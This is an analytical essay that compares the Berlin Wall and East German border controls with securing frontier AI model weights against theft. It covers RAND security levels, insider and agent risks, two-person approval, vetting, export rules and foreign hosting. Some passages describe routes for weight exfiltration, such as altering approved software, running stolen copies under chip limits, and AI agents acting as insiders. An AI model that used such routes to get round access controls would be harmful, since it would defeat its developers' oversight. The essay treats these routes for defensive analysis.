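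Builders replaced the barbed wire with concrete over the following days and weeks. The houses on one side of Bernauer Strasse stood in East Berlin, but the pavement outside them belonged to the West. The authorities bricked up the front doors and ground-floor windows, so residents had to use the courtyards to come and go. Later, the authorities evicted many of the residents.

The Western governments protested but did not try to reopen the border. Harrison and another historian, Merrilyn Thomas, agree that these governments were relieved, because they hoped the closure would make the situation more stable. The closure also left their own rights intact. Khrushchev did not let Ulbricht control the routes between West Berlin and West Germany, and Western officials could still enter East Berlin. In October, when East German guards tried to check some of those officials' papers, American and Soviet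 tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie for sixteen hours. Khrushchev had been right to fear a confrontation, but it was about Allied access rather than the refugees.

Historians disagree about how surprised the West was. Madarász cites Thomas, who found circumstantial evidence that the British knew of the plan beforehand and had signalled that they would accept it. Harrison thinks nobody has yet produced conclusive evidence of this.

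The closure worked quickly. West German figures imply that about 690 people a day arrived in 1961 up to 12 August. In 1962 about 60 a day arrived, and just over a quarter of them had broken through the border. The rest had permission to leave or took another route.

At least 140 people died at the Berlin Wall between 1961 and 1989. More than 600 were killed or fatally injured while trying to escape across East Germany's entire border with the West, including Berlin. East Germany also had to build and guard about 155 kilometres of barriers around West Berlin, and it kept strengthening them for years.

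### What SL4 and SL5 would demand

Closing the sector border meant giving up traffic that people on both sides found useful. Protecting weights against capable states would require a developer to make a similar sacrifice, mostly of research speed and convenience.

The measures RAND associates with SL4 include encrypting weights while a machine is using them. Some newer chips decrypt the weights only inside the processor, so the machine's memory never holds them in readable form. Before such a chip receives the key, it sends a signed statement of which software version it is running, and the server holding the key releases it only if the company has approved that version. An administrator can then keep the machine running without being able to read the weights.

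This makes ordinary engineering slower. Someone looking for a fault can't simply inspect the memory, and every software change needs approval before anyone can try it on the real weights. If each approval took half a day, a researcher used to trying six versions of a program in a day, one after another, would get through two.

SL4 also includes hardware limits on output and integrity tests of staff. For example, a company might have someone offer an engineer a fake bribe to see whether the engineer reports it. These tests may catch people whom background checks missed, but staff who learn of them may trust the company less.

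At SL5 the weights are on a completely isolated network, and someone supervises everyone who enters. A hacker abroad then has no connection to attack, so a thief has to get a person or a device inside. The origin of the equipment therefore matters much more, since a hostile state could tamper with a chip before delivery or hide a program in a software update. The company has to inspect what it brings in, and its researchers have to travel to the weights.

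Isolation is hardest for a model that is already on sale. RAND notes that customers usually need these models to be online at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate them. A developer would have to stop selling such a model in the usual way while it was isolated.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports much the same requirements from Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official. Companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta adds that this could slow model development, though it is unclear by how much.

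The first barriers in Berlin went up in a night, but SL5 would take years because a developer has to build secure sites and find trustworthy suppliers. A developer can disconnect a cluster of machines in minutes, so the closest equivalent to Berlin's barbed wire would be to take the most valuable model off the network and stop copying it to new places while building the permanent protections.

### Where the laboratories stand

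On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees. A company below SL3 may not reliably stop even those. The report's sources were two people familiar with security reviews of the companies, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Rosen told the newspaper that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

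Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, but an outside reviewer can miss vulnerabilities as easily as existing protections.

But Anthropic does not claim to have reached SL4. In its August risk report, as in February's, it excluded sophisticated insiders and capable states from the attackers it claims to protect against, and added that no frontier developer could currently stop them. The dispute is therefore about whether Anthropic has fully reached SL3, and both sides accept that a determined state could probably get past its defences.

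ai.rud.is lists the main controls in the August report. Two people must approve any access to the weights, and machines may run only programs on an approved list. Staff with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour, and the system rejects sensitive commands from unapproved locations. These would make life difficult for a thief who has stolen one password. They would do less against a state that can exploit a flaw in the software enforcing them.

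Anthropic also expects the task to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from several providers, whose security varies, and it thinks the models available to attackers are improving faster than defences. A company could therefore strengthen its security every year and still fall behind the states it is worried about.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring people with experience of espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises another Financial Times article, from November, about these hires. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Its board includes a retired general who once led the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, and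 its national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

OpenAI has installed turnstiles in its offices and screened off some areas with what the newspaper called "tented spaces". At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

These steps should help against recruitment and physical intrusion, and they are easy to adopt because they leave most research undisturbed, but they can't replace isolation. East Germany also relied heavily on informers and police checks while a veto kept it from closing the border, though for a developer the obstacle is usually expense.

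### Who could order full protection

A developer is much better placed than Ulbricht in one respect, because it doesn't need a foreign government's consent to encrypt its weights or disconnect a cluster. It has less authority in data centres that belong to other companies, but it can still decide not to put its best model there.

At SL5, the developer begins to depend on the state. An intelligence agency may know which suppliers a hostile government has compromised or which employees it has approached, and a private company generally can't learn this on its own. Rosen argues that AI companies would benefit from access to classified threat assessments and government expertise. RAND also expected companies to need such help, but its 2024 study left government action out of scope and focused on what companies could do themselves.

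Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser and one of the experts RAND consulted, wants the government to do more than offer help. She told the Financial Times that the labs could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". A requirement would shift the decision from the companies to the government, which would first need the legal power to impose it and inspectors able to tell whether a company had complied.

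Some current proposals focus on what companies disclose. In June Anthropic (2026) proposed that federal law require developers to publish the results of their risk tests, a safety framework and a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic acknowledged that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI. Publishing too much detail about weight security could help a thief, so an inspector would need access to details withheld from the public.

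Government help would probably come with conditions, as Soviet consent did. Once agencies share secrets with a company and help vet its staff, they may want a say in whom it hires and where it builds. A developer that dislikes these conditions has a reason to delay asking for help, even if it wants the protection.

### Who would pay

East Germany was losing people through Berlin, but the Soviet Union would have to deal with the West's reaction to closing the border. An AI developer can order protection for its own model weights and would bear most of the cost, but other people could suffer much of the damage from a theft.

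Recent work on encryption shows how large that damage might be. Mehta reports that, according to US officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards. Faisal reports that on 2 December the NSA called recent undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. If a hostile state stole a model that could repeat such discoveries, the theft might harm banks, hospitals and anyone else whose records depended on the old encryption.

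Suppose, for illustration, that a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and that isolating its weights would slow its research by 10 per cent. Over a year, it would lose 1.2 months of progress. If a theft would wipe out the whole six-month lead, isolation is worth it to the developer only if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 6).

Suppose a theft would also do three times as much harm to everyone else as to the developer. The total harm then equals a loss of 24 months, and isolation is worth it to society if it cuts the chance of theft by more than 1.2 ÷ 24, or 5 percentage points. A measure that cut the chance by 10 points would be worthwhile for the public but not for the company. The real numbers could be very different, but a developer that counts only its own losses will tend to choose too little protection.

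A government could deal with this by requiring the protection or by paying for some of it. Public money would reduce the developer's costs for buildings and equipment, but it would do less to make up for lost research time, which is likely to matter more to a company in a close race.

### Whether a rival's progress plays the part of diplomatic risk

Competition could delay full protection of weights much as fear of the West delayed the closure of the border. In both cases, acting has immediate drawbacks, and the people who could act may hope to limit their losses another way. Khrushchev hoped for a treaty, and a developer may hope that better monitoring will be enough.

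Khrushchev's risk was greatest in the days around the closure and much smaller once the Western powers had accepted it. The competitive disadvantage of isolating weights is likely to last longer, because isolation would keep slowing a developer's work, and the developer would be at a disadvantage for as long as its rivals did not do the same.

A rule that applied to every developer in a country would remove most of the disadvantage any one of them would face against the others, which is a good argument for Neuberger's position. The rule would not slow developers abroad, but foreign rivals are also among the most likely to benefit from a theft. Competition therefore gives a government a reason to protect the weights as well as a reason to hurry development. Moscow's fear of a confrontation, by contrast, was only a reason not to close the border.

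EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has postponed its next frontier training run until at least January 2027 and introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers can use newly trained frontier models. The pause shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up some speed despite competition, though a temporary pause is a smaller sacrifice than permanent isolation.

Moscow also had better evidence that half-measures were failing than an AI developer would have. Its diplomats could read the refugee figures every month, and anyone could see the queues in West Berlin. Stealing a model leaves the original in place, so a developer that hasn't noticed a theft may believe for years that its monitoring works. East Germany still had about 17 million people when it closed the border, but a developer that waits for proof of a theft before isolating its weights can protect only the models that haven't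 already been stolen.

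## Border guards, approved travellers and other insiders

After closing the Berlin border, East Germany depended on guards who could leave more easily than almost anyone else. In 1961, 293 members of the army's border command deserted, 135 before the border closed on 13 August and 158 from that day on. These figures come from a January 1962 secret police report in Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi files. Desertions rose from about four a week before the closure to about eight a week afterwards.

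The police and fire services, by contrast, lost 98 people that year, only seven of them after the closure. Most of the others had gone through West Berlin, often during annual leave, which delayed the search for them. Closing the sector border removed that route. Guards on the inner German border had never needed it, because they could cross in the stretch they patrolled.

The Stasi blamed the rise in desertions partly on Western attempts to influence the guards and partly on hasty recruitment. A recruitment drive by the communist youth organisation, the Free German Youth, had brought in many inexperienced young men, and the authorities did not have time to check them all before they went on duty. Fifty of the 158 who deserted after the closure had joined on 1 August or later. Some may have joined in order to leave, since guards still had the access to the border that civilians had lost.

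### Watching the guards

Border guards worked in pairs, and each was supposed to stop the other from leaving. Commanders changed the pairs and tried to keep friends apart, so two guards had little chance to plan an escape together. They preferred recruits without close relatives in the West. If a guard fled, his family faced the same state penalties as other refugees' relatives.

In 1961 many guards got around the pairing rule easily. Some slipped away when their partner was not paying attention, and others left their partner against orders. Some escaped on a day off, often after a visit to a pub where they had apparently discussed the plan. They usually crossed near their own post, where they knew the ground and some of the local people.

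The Stasi also watched the units from inside. After the Wall went up, a department of 77 people monitored the two riot-police brigades on the Berlin border and two reserve brigades, according to Stasi-Mediathek. In other riot-police brigades, Stasi officers wore police uniform, listened for complaints and tried to identify likely deserters. Failing to report a colleague's plans to desert was a crime, and in 1961 the authorities arrested 27 members of the armed forces and police for helping a deserter or failing to report one.

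That year they also arrested 124 people for planning to desert, which the Stasi noted was "only 17%" of the number who had succeeded. This implies the authorities stopped about one deserter in seven, close to the rate for the police cordon around Berlin. Among border guards, they stopped only about one in ten.

An analysis from the late 1970s by the MfS, the Stasi's official abbreviation, gives comparable figures for a later year:

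| | Deserted | Stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border guards, 1961 | 293 | 34 | 10% |
| Other forces, 1961 | about 440 | 90 | 17% |
| Border guards, late 1970s | 8 | 6 | 43% |
| Other forces, late 1970s | 1 | 32 | 97% |

Desertion by border guards had almost ended, but it is hard to tell how much the watchers and the changing pairs contributed, because the state had also strengthened the barriers. The share stopped is also only a rough measure, since some of the people arrested might never have gone. Comparing the two groups in the same year is more useful. By the late 1970s a soldier from an ordinary barracks had almost no chance of getting out, but more than half of the border guards who tried still succeeded. Unlike a guard, who was already at the border, a soldier had to reach it and get past the guards.

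The remaining deserters used their positions to escape. Around 1981 a non-commissioned officer who maintained the electronic signal fence switched off its alarm to prepare his escape, according to another MfS report. In 1986, 14 people deserted to the West, up from nine the year before, and the MfS recorded all 14 as border troops. Four left in pairs and ten left alone, and six of those ten shot, disarmed, knocked down or locked up the guard on duty with them.

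Watching the guards took a lot of work. Among about 14,000 riot police in the later years, the Stasi opened roughly five full investigations and 85 personal checks a year. Its inquiries into desertions in the early 1980s found that most deserters rejected aspects of East German life or were drawn to the West. The final triggers included impersonal treatment by their superiors, which more informers were unlikely to fix.

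Border service may also have contributed to suicides among the guards. Staadt estimates in *Suizide in den Grenztruppen* that at least 400 to 500 members of the border police and border troops killed themselves between 1949 and 1989. The estimate is extrapolated from incomplete records, and the total does not show how many of these deaths were related to the state's surveillance of its guards.

### People the state let out

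East Germany also had to trust the engineers, scientists and trade officials it needed to send to the West. It called those it cleared for these trips *Reisekader*, or travel cadres. The Stasi looked into their politics, marriages and Western contacts before approving them. Their spouses and children usually stayed at home, which gave the travellers a strong reason to return.

Vetting could not determine what a traveller would do once abroad. One of the seven police and fire service members who deserted after August 1961 left on a passport for foreign travel. The published yearly statistics do not list non-returning travellers separately, so they do not show how often vetting failed. The state could reduce the risk by approving fewer people, but each refusal meant that the applicant missed a conference or that someone else had to negotiate a sale.

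The state let other people leave permanently. Görtemaker (2024), in *Republikflucht und Ausreisen*, puts the number who left legally between 1961 and 1988 at about 400,000, most of them pensioners and people on disability pensions. The yearly figures in German History in Documents and Images add up to about 383,000 legal departures. By those figures, nine to ten people left with permission for each one who broke through the border.

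When pensioners left, the economy lost no labour and the state no longer had to support them. The government could also sharply increase the number of permits when it chose. Legal departures rose from 7,729 in 1983 to 34,982 in 1984, then fell to 18,752 in 1985.

East Germany also sold the freedom of political prisoners to the West German government, though sources disagree on how many. The yearly figures in German History in Documents and Images add up to 31,668 between 1964 and 1989, or 33,755 with the 2,087 people listed under an amnesty in 1972. Görtemaker gives about 35,000 for 1961 to 1988, but the yearly figures through 1988 add up to only 31,980, even with the amnesty. Rounding and any releases before 1964 might explain some of the gap.

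A developer can make a similar choice when it publishes an old model that no longer gives it an advantage. But the developer then gives up control over who uses the model, whereas East Germany could let one pensioner leave without letting everyone leave. Selling a complete copy to one customer is not much safer unless the customer guards it as well as the developer would.

### What insiders have taken from AI companies

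The best-documented insider theft at a leading AI company involved plans for chips and software. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) lists Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card as the subjects of those pages, but does not list model weights.

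A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but left the trade-secret convictions in place (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to a day less than one year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

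Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, the uploads went on for almost a year, and Ding still worked at Google when he downloaded the documents to a personal computer in December 2023.

Weights would have been much harder to take this way. At a megabyte a page, which is a high estimate, 2,000 pages come to two gigabytes, a thousandth the size of a 2-terabyte model. Over a connection limited to a million bits a second, copying the documents would take about four and a half hours, and copying the model would take about 185 days. Ding's case is therefore good evidence that an insider can steal documents, but weaker evidence that one could steal weights from a company that tightly limits outgoing data.

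The second case has not yet come to trial. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI had found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed the engineer checking behind the television. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

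The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news article, cites The Wall Street Journal for this. Prosecutors say they found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations on the engineer's computer, many containing what may be trade secrets. The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia, the engineer's home country. Jury selection starts on 20 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which summarises both positions from a CNBC report. A judge granted $1 million bail in November, citing insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

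No employee of a leading developer is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. This is somewhat reassuring, but a theft can go unnoticed, and a company that notices one may prefer not to announce it.

The two known leaks of leading models look more like the case of an approved traveller who did not come back. Meta had given its 2023 model to researchers who applied for it, and a copy soon appeared on a public forum. Mistral's chief executive blamed its leak in January 2024 on an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had already sent complete copies to people outside the company. It could ask them not to share the file but had no practical way to stop them. Any developer that hands out complete copies has the same weakness, however carefully it chooses the recipients.

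### Two approvals instead of two guards

Anthropic requires two people to approve any access to its model weights, which works on the same principle as pairing border guards. Software can enforce this rule better than posting two guards in a watchtower could. Six of the guards who deserted in 1986 overpowered or shot the person on duty with them. A thief who overpowered a colleague would still need the second approval, and would have to persuade or trick the colleague into giving it, or steal their login.

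The two pairs who fled together are a closer parallel. Suppose one engineer in 100 would help with a theft. If a thief can choose the second approver from 100 colleagues, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one would agree. If the system picks the approver at random, the chance falls to 1 per cent. East Germany changed its pairs for the same purpose. The system must also stop a thief from repeating the request until it picks someone willing to help, for instance by alerting the security team whenever someone refuses.

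Carelessness is probably a bigger problem than conspiracy. A reviewer who gets thirty requests a day, nearly all of them legitimate, will soon approve them without much thought. In 1961 border guards were able to desert because their partners were not paying attention, and an inattentive reviewer gives a thief the same opportunity. A company can reduce this risk by making access to the weights rare enough that each request seems unusual, which also spares its engineers from waiting for approvals.

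### Vetting and monitoring

A company that is growing quickly and wants new staff to start work at once faces a pressure similar to the one behind East Germany's hasty recruitment in 1961. The company can let a new employee begin on other tasks while it finishes the checks. East Germany was much less able to wait, because it had just closed a border and needed guards for it.

Vetting before hiring also misses people who change later. According to Reuters, Ding joined Google in 2019 and began stealing three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. A check in 2019 could not have revealed that offer. Repeating the checks would help, but employees would have to answer questions about their debts, relationships and other job offers for as long as they had access.

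Such checks also cast suspicion on many honest people. Suppose that two of a company's 2,000 employees would steal the weights, and that a check flags 80 per cent of such people and 5 per cent of everyone else. It would probably flag one or both thieves, along with about 100 honest employees. Dismissing them all would be unjust and expensive, so the company would have to investigate each one. If only 50 people could reach the weights, the same check would flag two or three honest people, and the company could investigate each case properly.

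East Germany used families to keep its guards and travellers from defecting, but a company cannot decently do the same. A foreign intelligence service can use this pressure to make an engineer help steal the weights, if the engineer's parents or children live within its reach. Vetting can identify which employees are exposed, but they are more likely to report a threat if the company offers help instead of simply taking away their job.

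Monitoring has improved more than vetting. Stasi officers had to guess from complaints and friendships who might leave. With access logs, a company can watch the weights closely without asking colleagues to inform on one another or collecting their opinions. These logs would not have caught a microphone behind a television, because it never touches the company's network. OpenAI found the device within days of its alleged installation, but prosecutors say the recordings were made throughout September.

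### Using weights without being able to read them

East Germany's guards had to watch, patrol and sometimes repair the border fence, which gave them the access they needed to cross it. The state therefore tried to make them less willing to leave, by posting a second guard, using informers and threatening their relatives. It could automate parts of the border, but it still needed people to maintain the equipment, such as the officer who switched off the fence alarm.

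With hardware that decrypts the weights only inside the processor, researchers and administrators can do their jobs but have nothing complete to copy, even if anger, debt or threats from a foreign government give them a motive. Developers now also treat AI agents with access to their internal systems as insider risks, and the same hardware can limit what an agent can take.

This removes the cause of the guards' desertions for most of a developer's staff, but a few people are still in a position much like a guard's. Someone has to control the encryption keys and approve the software that may receive them. An engineer who can change that software could add a few lines that write the decrypted weights somewhere else. The developer also has to trust the chip manufacturer's staff, whom it cannot vet itself, because a flaw in the processor could expose the weights to someone who knows about it.

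Two-person approval and repeated vetting make more sense for this smaller group than for a whole company. Both people who approve a software change should be able to understand it, since approval from someone who cannot read the code adds little. Few engineers may be qualified to do this, and they will often know one another well, so an AI company will find it harder to avoid pairing friends than East German commanders did when assigning guards to shifts.

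## Escape through third countries, and weights held in other jurisdictions

After August 1961, an East German without permission to go west could still book a holiday in Bulgaria, Hungary or Czechoslovakia. All three were allies of East Germany and bordered countries outside the Soviet bloc. However heavily East Germany fortified its own border, it depended on these allies to stop its citizens from leaving through theirs.

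### How many went around the Wall

The yearly table in German History in Documents and Images separates people who broke through the fortifications from those who left "via third countries, etc.". These are the sums for each period:

| Years | Through the fortifications | Via third countries, etc. | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–66 | 16,673 | 45,241 | 2.7 |
| 1967–71 | 5,264 | 22,186 | 4.2 |
| 1972–76 | 5,339 | 23,165 | 4.3 |
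| 1977–81 | 2,367 | 13,620 | 5.8 |
| 1982–88 | 1,951 | 30,853 | 15.8 |

Over the whole period, about 135,000 people left by the second group of routes, more than four times as many as broke through the border. The ratio rose as East Germany strengthened its fortifications, but until about 1981 this was because both numbers were falling and border breakthroughs fell faster. Departures via third countries dropped from about 9,000 a year in the first period to 2,700 a year in the fourth, so most of the people the fortifications stopped do not seem to have found another way out.

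The "etc." is also broad. The table puts 43,117 people in this column for the last months of 1961 alone, and many of them were probably already in the West when the border closed. The column may also include people who took a permitted trip to West Germany and stayed.

Estimates for particular borders are much lower. *Stories of another escape route out of East Germany*, published by History News Network, reports the political scientist Stefan Appelius's estimate that at least 4,500 people from various communist countries tried to cross the Bulgarian border during the Cold War, and that at least 100 of them were killed. Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Why were the East Germans taking the Romania route to West Germany?* reports from the Stasi archive that for every East German who tried to cross the border between Romania and Yugoslavia, eight tried the Bulgarian border and ten the Hungarian.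 If all 4,500 people in Bulgaria had been East Germans, these ratios would give about 10,700 attempts across the three borders. Appelius's figure is a minimum, but even several times that number would not account for most of the 135,000. Probably fairly few people escaped by the holiday routes while the allies guarded them.

### Guarding an ally's border

*Opfer an der verlängerten Mauer* (Appelius, 2011) shows that many East Germans were wrong to think escaping through Bulgaria would be easier than crossing the inner German border. Bulgaria's borders with Greece and Turkey lay behind a restricted zone fifteen kilometres deep, followed by a ploughed strip and a fence two and a half metres high with alarm wires. Guards patrolled both sides of the fence, which stood three to five kilometres short of the actual border, so some people who climbed it thought they had escaped and then met a Bulgarian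 soldier.

Bulgaria had sealed these borders in 1944 because of its own quarrels with Greece and Turkey. It was less eager to punish Germans, since it wanted West German tourists and their hard currency. In 1962 a court in Sofia gave two brothers, one East German and one West German, only four months in prison for trying to leave with a false passport. The director of the state travel agency later cited such light sentences to show that Bulgaria sympathized with divided families.

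East Germany responded with a treaty, ratified in September 1964, that made leaving without permission an extraditable offence. Stasi officers could question prisoners in Bulgaria, nominally on behalf of the Bulgarian police, and formally arrested them when their plane landed in East Berlin. The usual sentence was about two years. Brigitte Schubert, a 22-year-old typist, was one of those sent back. Her mother could emigrate as a pensioner, but the authorities refused to let Schubert go with her. Bulgarian guards noticed in July 1965 that Schubert's passport was false, and she was returned to East Berlin that September.

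From May 1964 the Stasi also kept its own group in Bulgaria during the holiday season. The officers posed as civilians, and some brought their wives to make the cover more convincing. Colleagues at home told them which suspicious travellers to expect, and tour guides had to report anyone who went missing. By 1969 the Stasi considered more than 5,000 of these guides necessary to its work. It set up similar groups in Czechoslovakia and Hungary from 1965. In a 1969 agreement, Hungary promised not to let East Germans travel on to any country for which they had no valid papers.

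East Germany relied on its allies for information about escapes. In June 1965 Bulgarian guards shot Werner Gambke, an East German agricultural scientist, near the Greek border and buried him there. The village defence council wrote to his mother, but Appelius found no Stasi file on him and concludes that the Stasi's group in Bulgaria never heard of his death. Four years later two Stasi officers spent three days inspecting Sofia airport and reported that people could still get out by swapping passports, which the Stasi could not prevent without Bulgarian help.

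### Hungary opens its border

In May 1989 Hungary began taking down the fence on its border with Austria. On 12 June it became bound by the Geneva Convention on Refugees, which forbids sending refugees back to persecution. Hertle explains in *The Fall of the Wall* that in July the Soviet Union officially gave up its claim to limit its allies' sovereignty, so their governments could no longer count on Soviet troops to keep them in power.

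East Germans on holiday in Hungary had started walking into Austria. By the end of July the Austrians had counted 237 of them since the border fence came down, and Hungary's interior ministry did not know what to tell its guards. In early August the foreign minister, Gyula Horn, went through the options with his deputy, László Kovács, who described the discussion a few months later in the Los Angeles Times' *The Curtain Rises* (1989). They immediately ruled out sending the East Germans back. Between 1,000 and 2,000 of them were waiting in Budapest, and the ministry guessed that there were another 10,000 in the rest of the country.

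The 1969 agreement was the main legal obstacle, because cancelling it required six months' notice. The ministry chose to suspend it instead, arguing that conditions had changed since 1969.

Many East Germans left before the lawyers had finished. About 600 crossed the border on 19 August during a "Pan-European Picnic", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chronology of an Exodus*. Five days later, 108 people left the West German embassy in Budapest with Red Cross documents. Horn and the prime minister, Miklós Németh, flew to West Germany on 25 August to meet Chancellor Helmut Kohl.

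On 31 August Horn went to East Berlin and urged the two German states to come to terms. If they did not, he said, Hungary would have to find its own solution. The East Germans wanted Hungary to persuade the refugees to go home. On 7 September the Hungarian government decided to let them leave, and the next day it told the East German ambassador that it would suspend the agreement at midnight on 10 September. East Germany demanded that Hungary reverse the decision, and Kovács refused. According to the Austrian count in *1989 Annus Mirabilis III*, some 10,000 people crossed into Austria on 11 September.

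Czechoslovakia had not opened its border to the West, so East Germans there climbed into the grounds of the West German embassy in Prague. By 25 September there were about 900 in the embassies in Prague and Warsaw, and within days there were thousands in Prague alone. East Germany let them go west by train. On 3 October, to stop others from reaching the West, it closed its border with Czechoslovakia, an ally, to anyone without a visa, and the demonstrations at home grew.

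### Why Hungary changed sides

Kovács said that Hungary had acted on human rights grounds and that nobody in the government had opposed the decision. But Hungary also badly needed money. *Vermerk des Bundesministers Genscher über das Gespräch des Bundeskanzlers Kohl* (Genscher, 1989), the West German foreign minister's note of the meeting on 25 August, records Németh describing Hungary's debts and asking whether it could count on Western support before his party's congress in October. The note doesn't mention the refugees. But Hertle writes that the border opening followed a secret agreement in which Bonn gave Hungary a credit of DM 500 million and promised to cover any losses from East German retaliation.

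Kovács recalled that he and Horn had decided to let people go before the meeting with Kohl. If he remembered the order of events correctly, the credit made the decision safer but did not cause it. His account may be unreliable, because officials who had just opened a border had reason to stress principle over money.

Like Hungary, Bulgaria in the 1960s wanted West German money, but it still sent East Germans back. Hungary in 1989 had much less to fear from Moscow, and its reformers wanted to be part of the West. It had kept the 1969 agreement for twenty years while doing so suited it. The controls failed because Hungary's interests had changed and East Germany could not close the Hungarian border itself. In Berlin before 1961, by contrast, the crossing had been open from the beginning because authority over the city was divided.

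### The American rule on exporting weights

A developer that serves its model from a data centre in another country similarly relies on a foreign state to respect its control of the weights. The developer's own government can limit this risk through export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these export controls, published the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also included what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls the first export controls on model weights. A new control list entry, 4E091, covered only the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

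The new administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, saying the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. BIS did not say at the time what would happen to the entry for weights. It formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that giving a foreigner access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology, which export law covers. But technology with no entry on the export control list generally needs a licence only for embargoed countries, blacklisted users and some military purposes. An American developer can therefore usually send its weights to a data centre in a friendly country without a licence.

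The government can still intervene case by case. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. On 26 June the government exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for one of the models, and on 30 June it lifted all the restrictions.

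Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented, because BIS had said in three advisory opinions that using software remotely was not an export. A customer sued, arguing partly that the government had exceeded its powers. The episode showed that the government can act against a named company within a day, but a letter like this does not replace a standing rule about where weights may go. Such a rule may also have to address free speech. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

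### Foreign subsidiaries and rented chips

The rule that removed the entry for weights also tightened the controls on chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent time in other countries on chips they could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a large amount of computing to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China, wherever the subsidiary is registered. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

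The parent-company test closes an obvious gap, but only for this rule. Another rule would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has suspended it until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026).

The limit also restricts training more effectively than it restricts the use of stolen weights. It applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. That is far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. But an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold a 2-terabyte model. Allowing 32 chips per copy to leave some working space, a company could run more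 than twenty copies of a stolen model without reaching the limit or bringing the weights into China.

### What the host state can do

To answer questions from a foreign data centre, a developer has to put the weights where another state's police and courts have authority. A judge there can order a search, or have machines seized in a commercial dispute. The government may be able to order local staff to cooperate and forbid them to tell the developer.

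Friendly democracies have such powers too. In early 2025 newspapers reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted customer data, and Apple then withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage in Britain. No government is known to have used a similar order to obtain model weights, but the case shows that a company with good technical protection may still have to choose between weakening it and withdrawing a service.

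Most hosts have good reason to leave the weights alone, because they want the investment and the jobs. Their interests could change after an election, during a war, in response to a better offer, or because of something the developer's own government does. In June 2026, customers worldwide lost two of Anthropic's models overnight because of a letter from Washington. A government that relied on such a model might well conclude that it needed its own copy.

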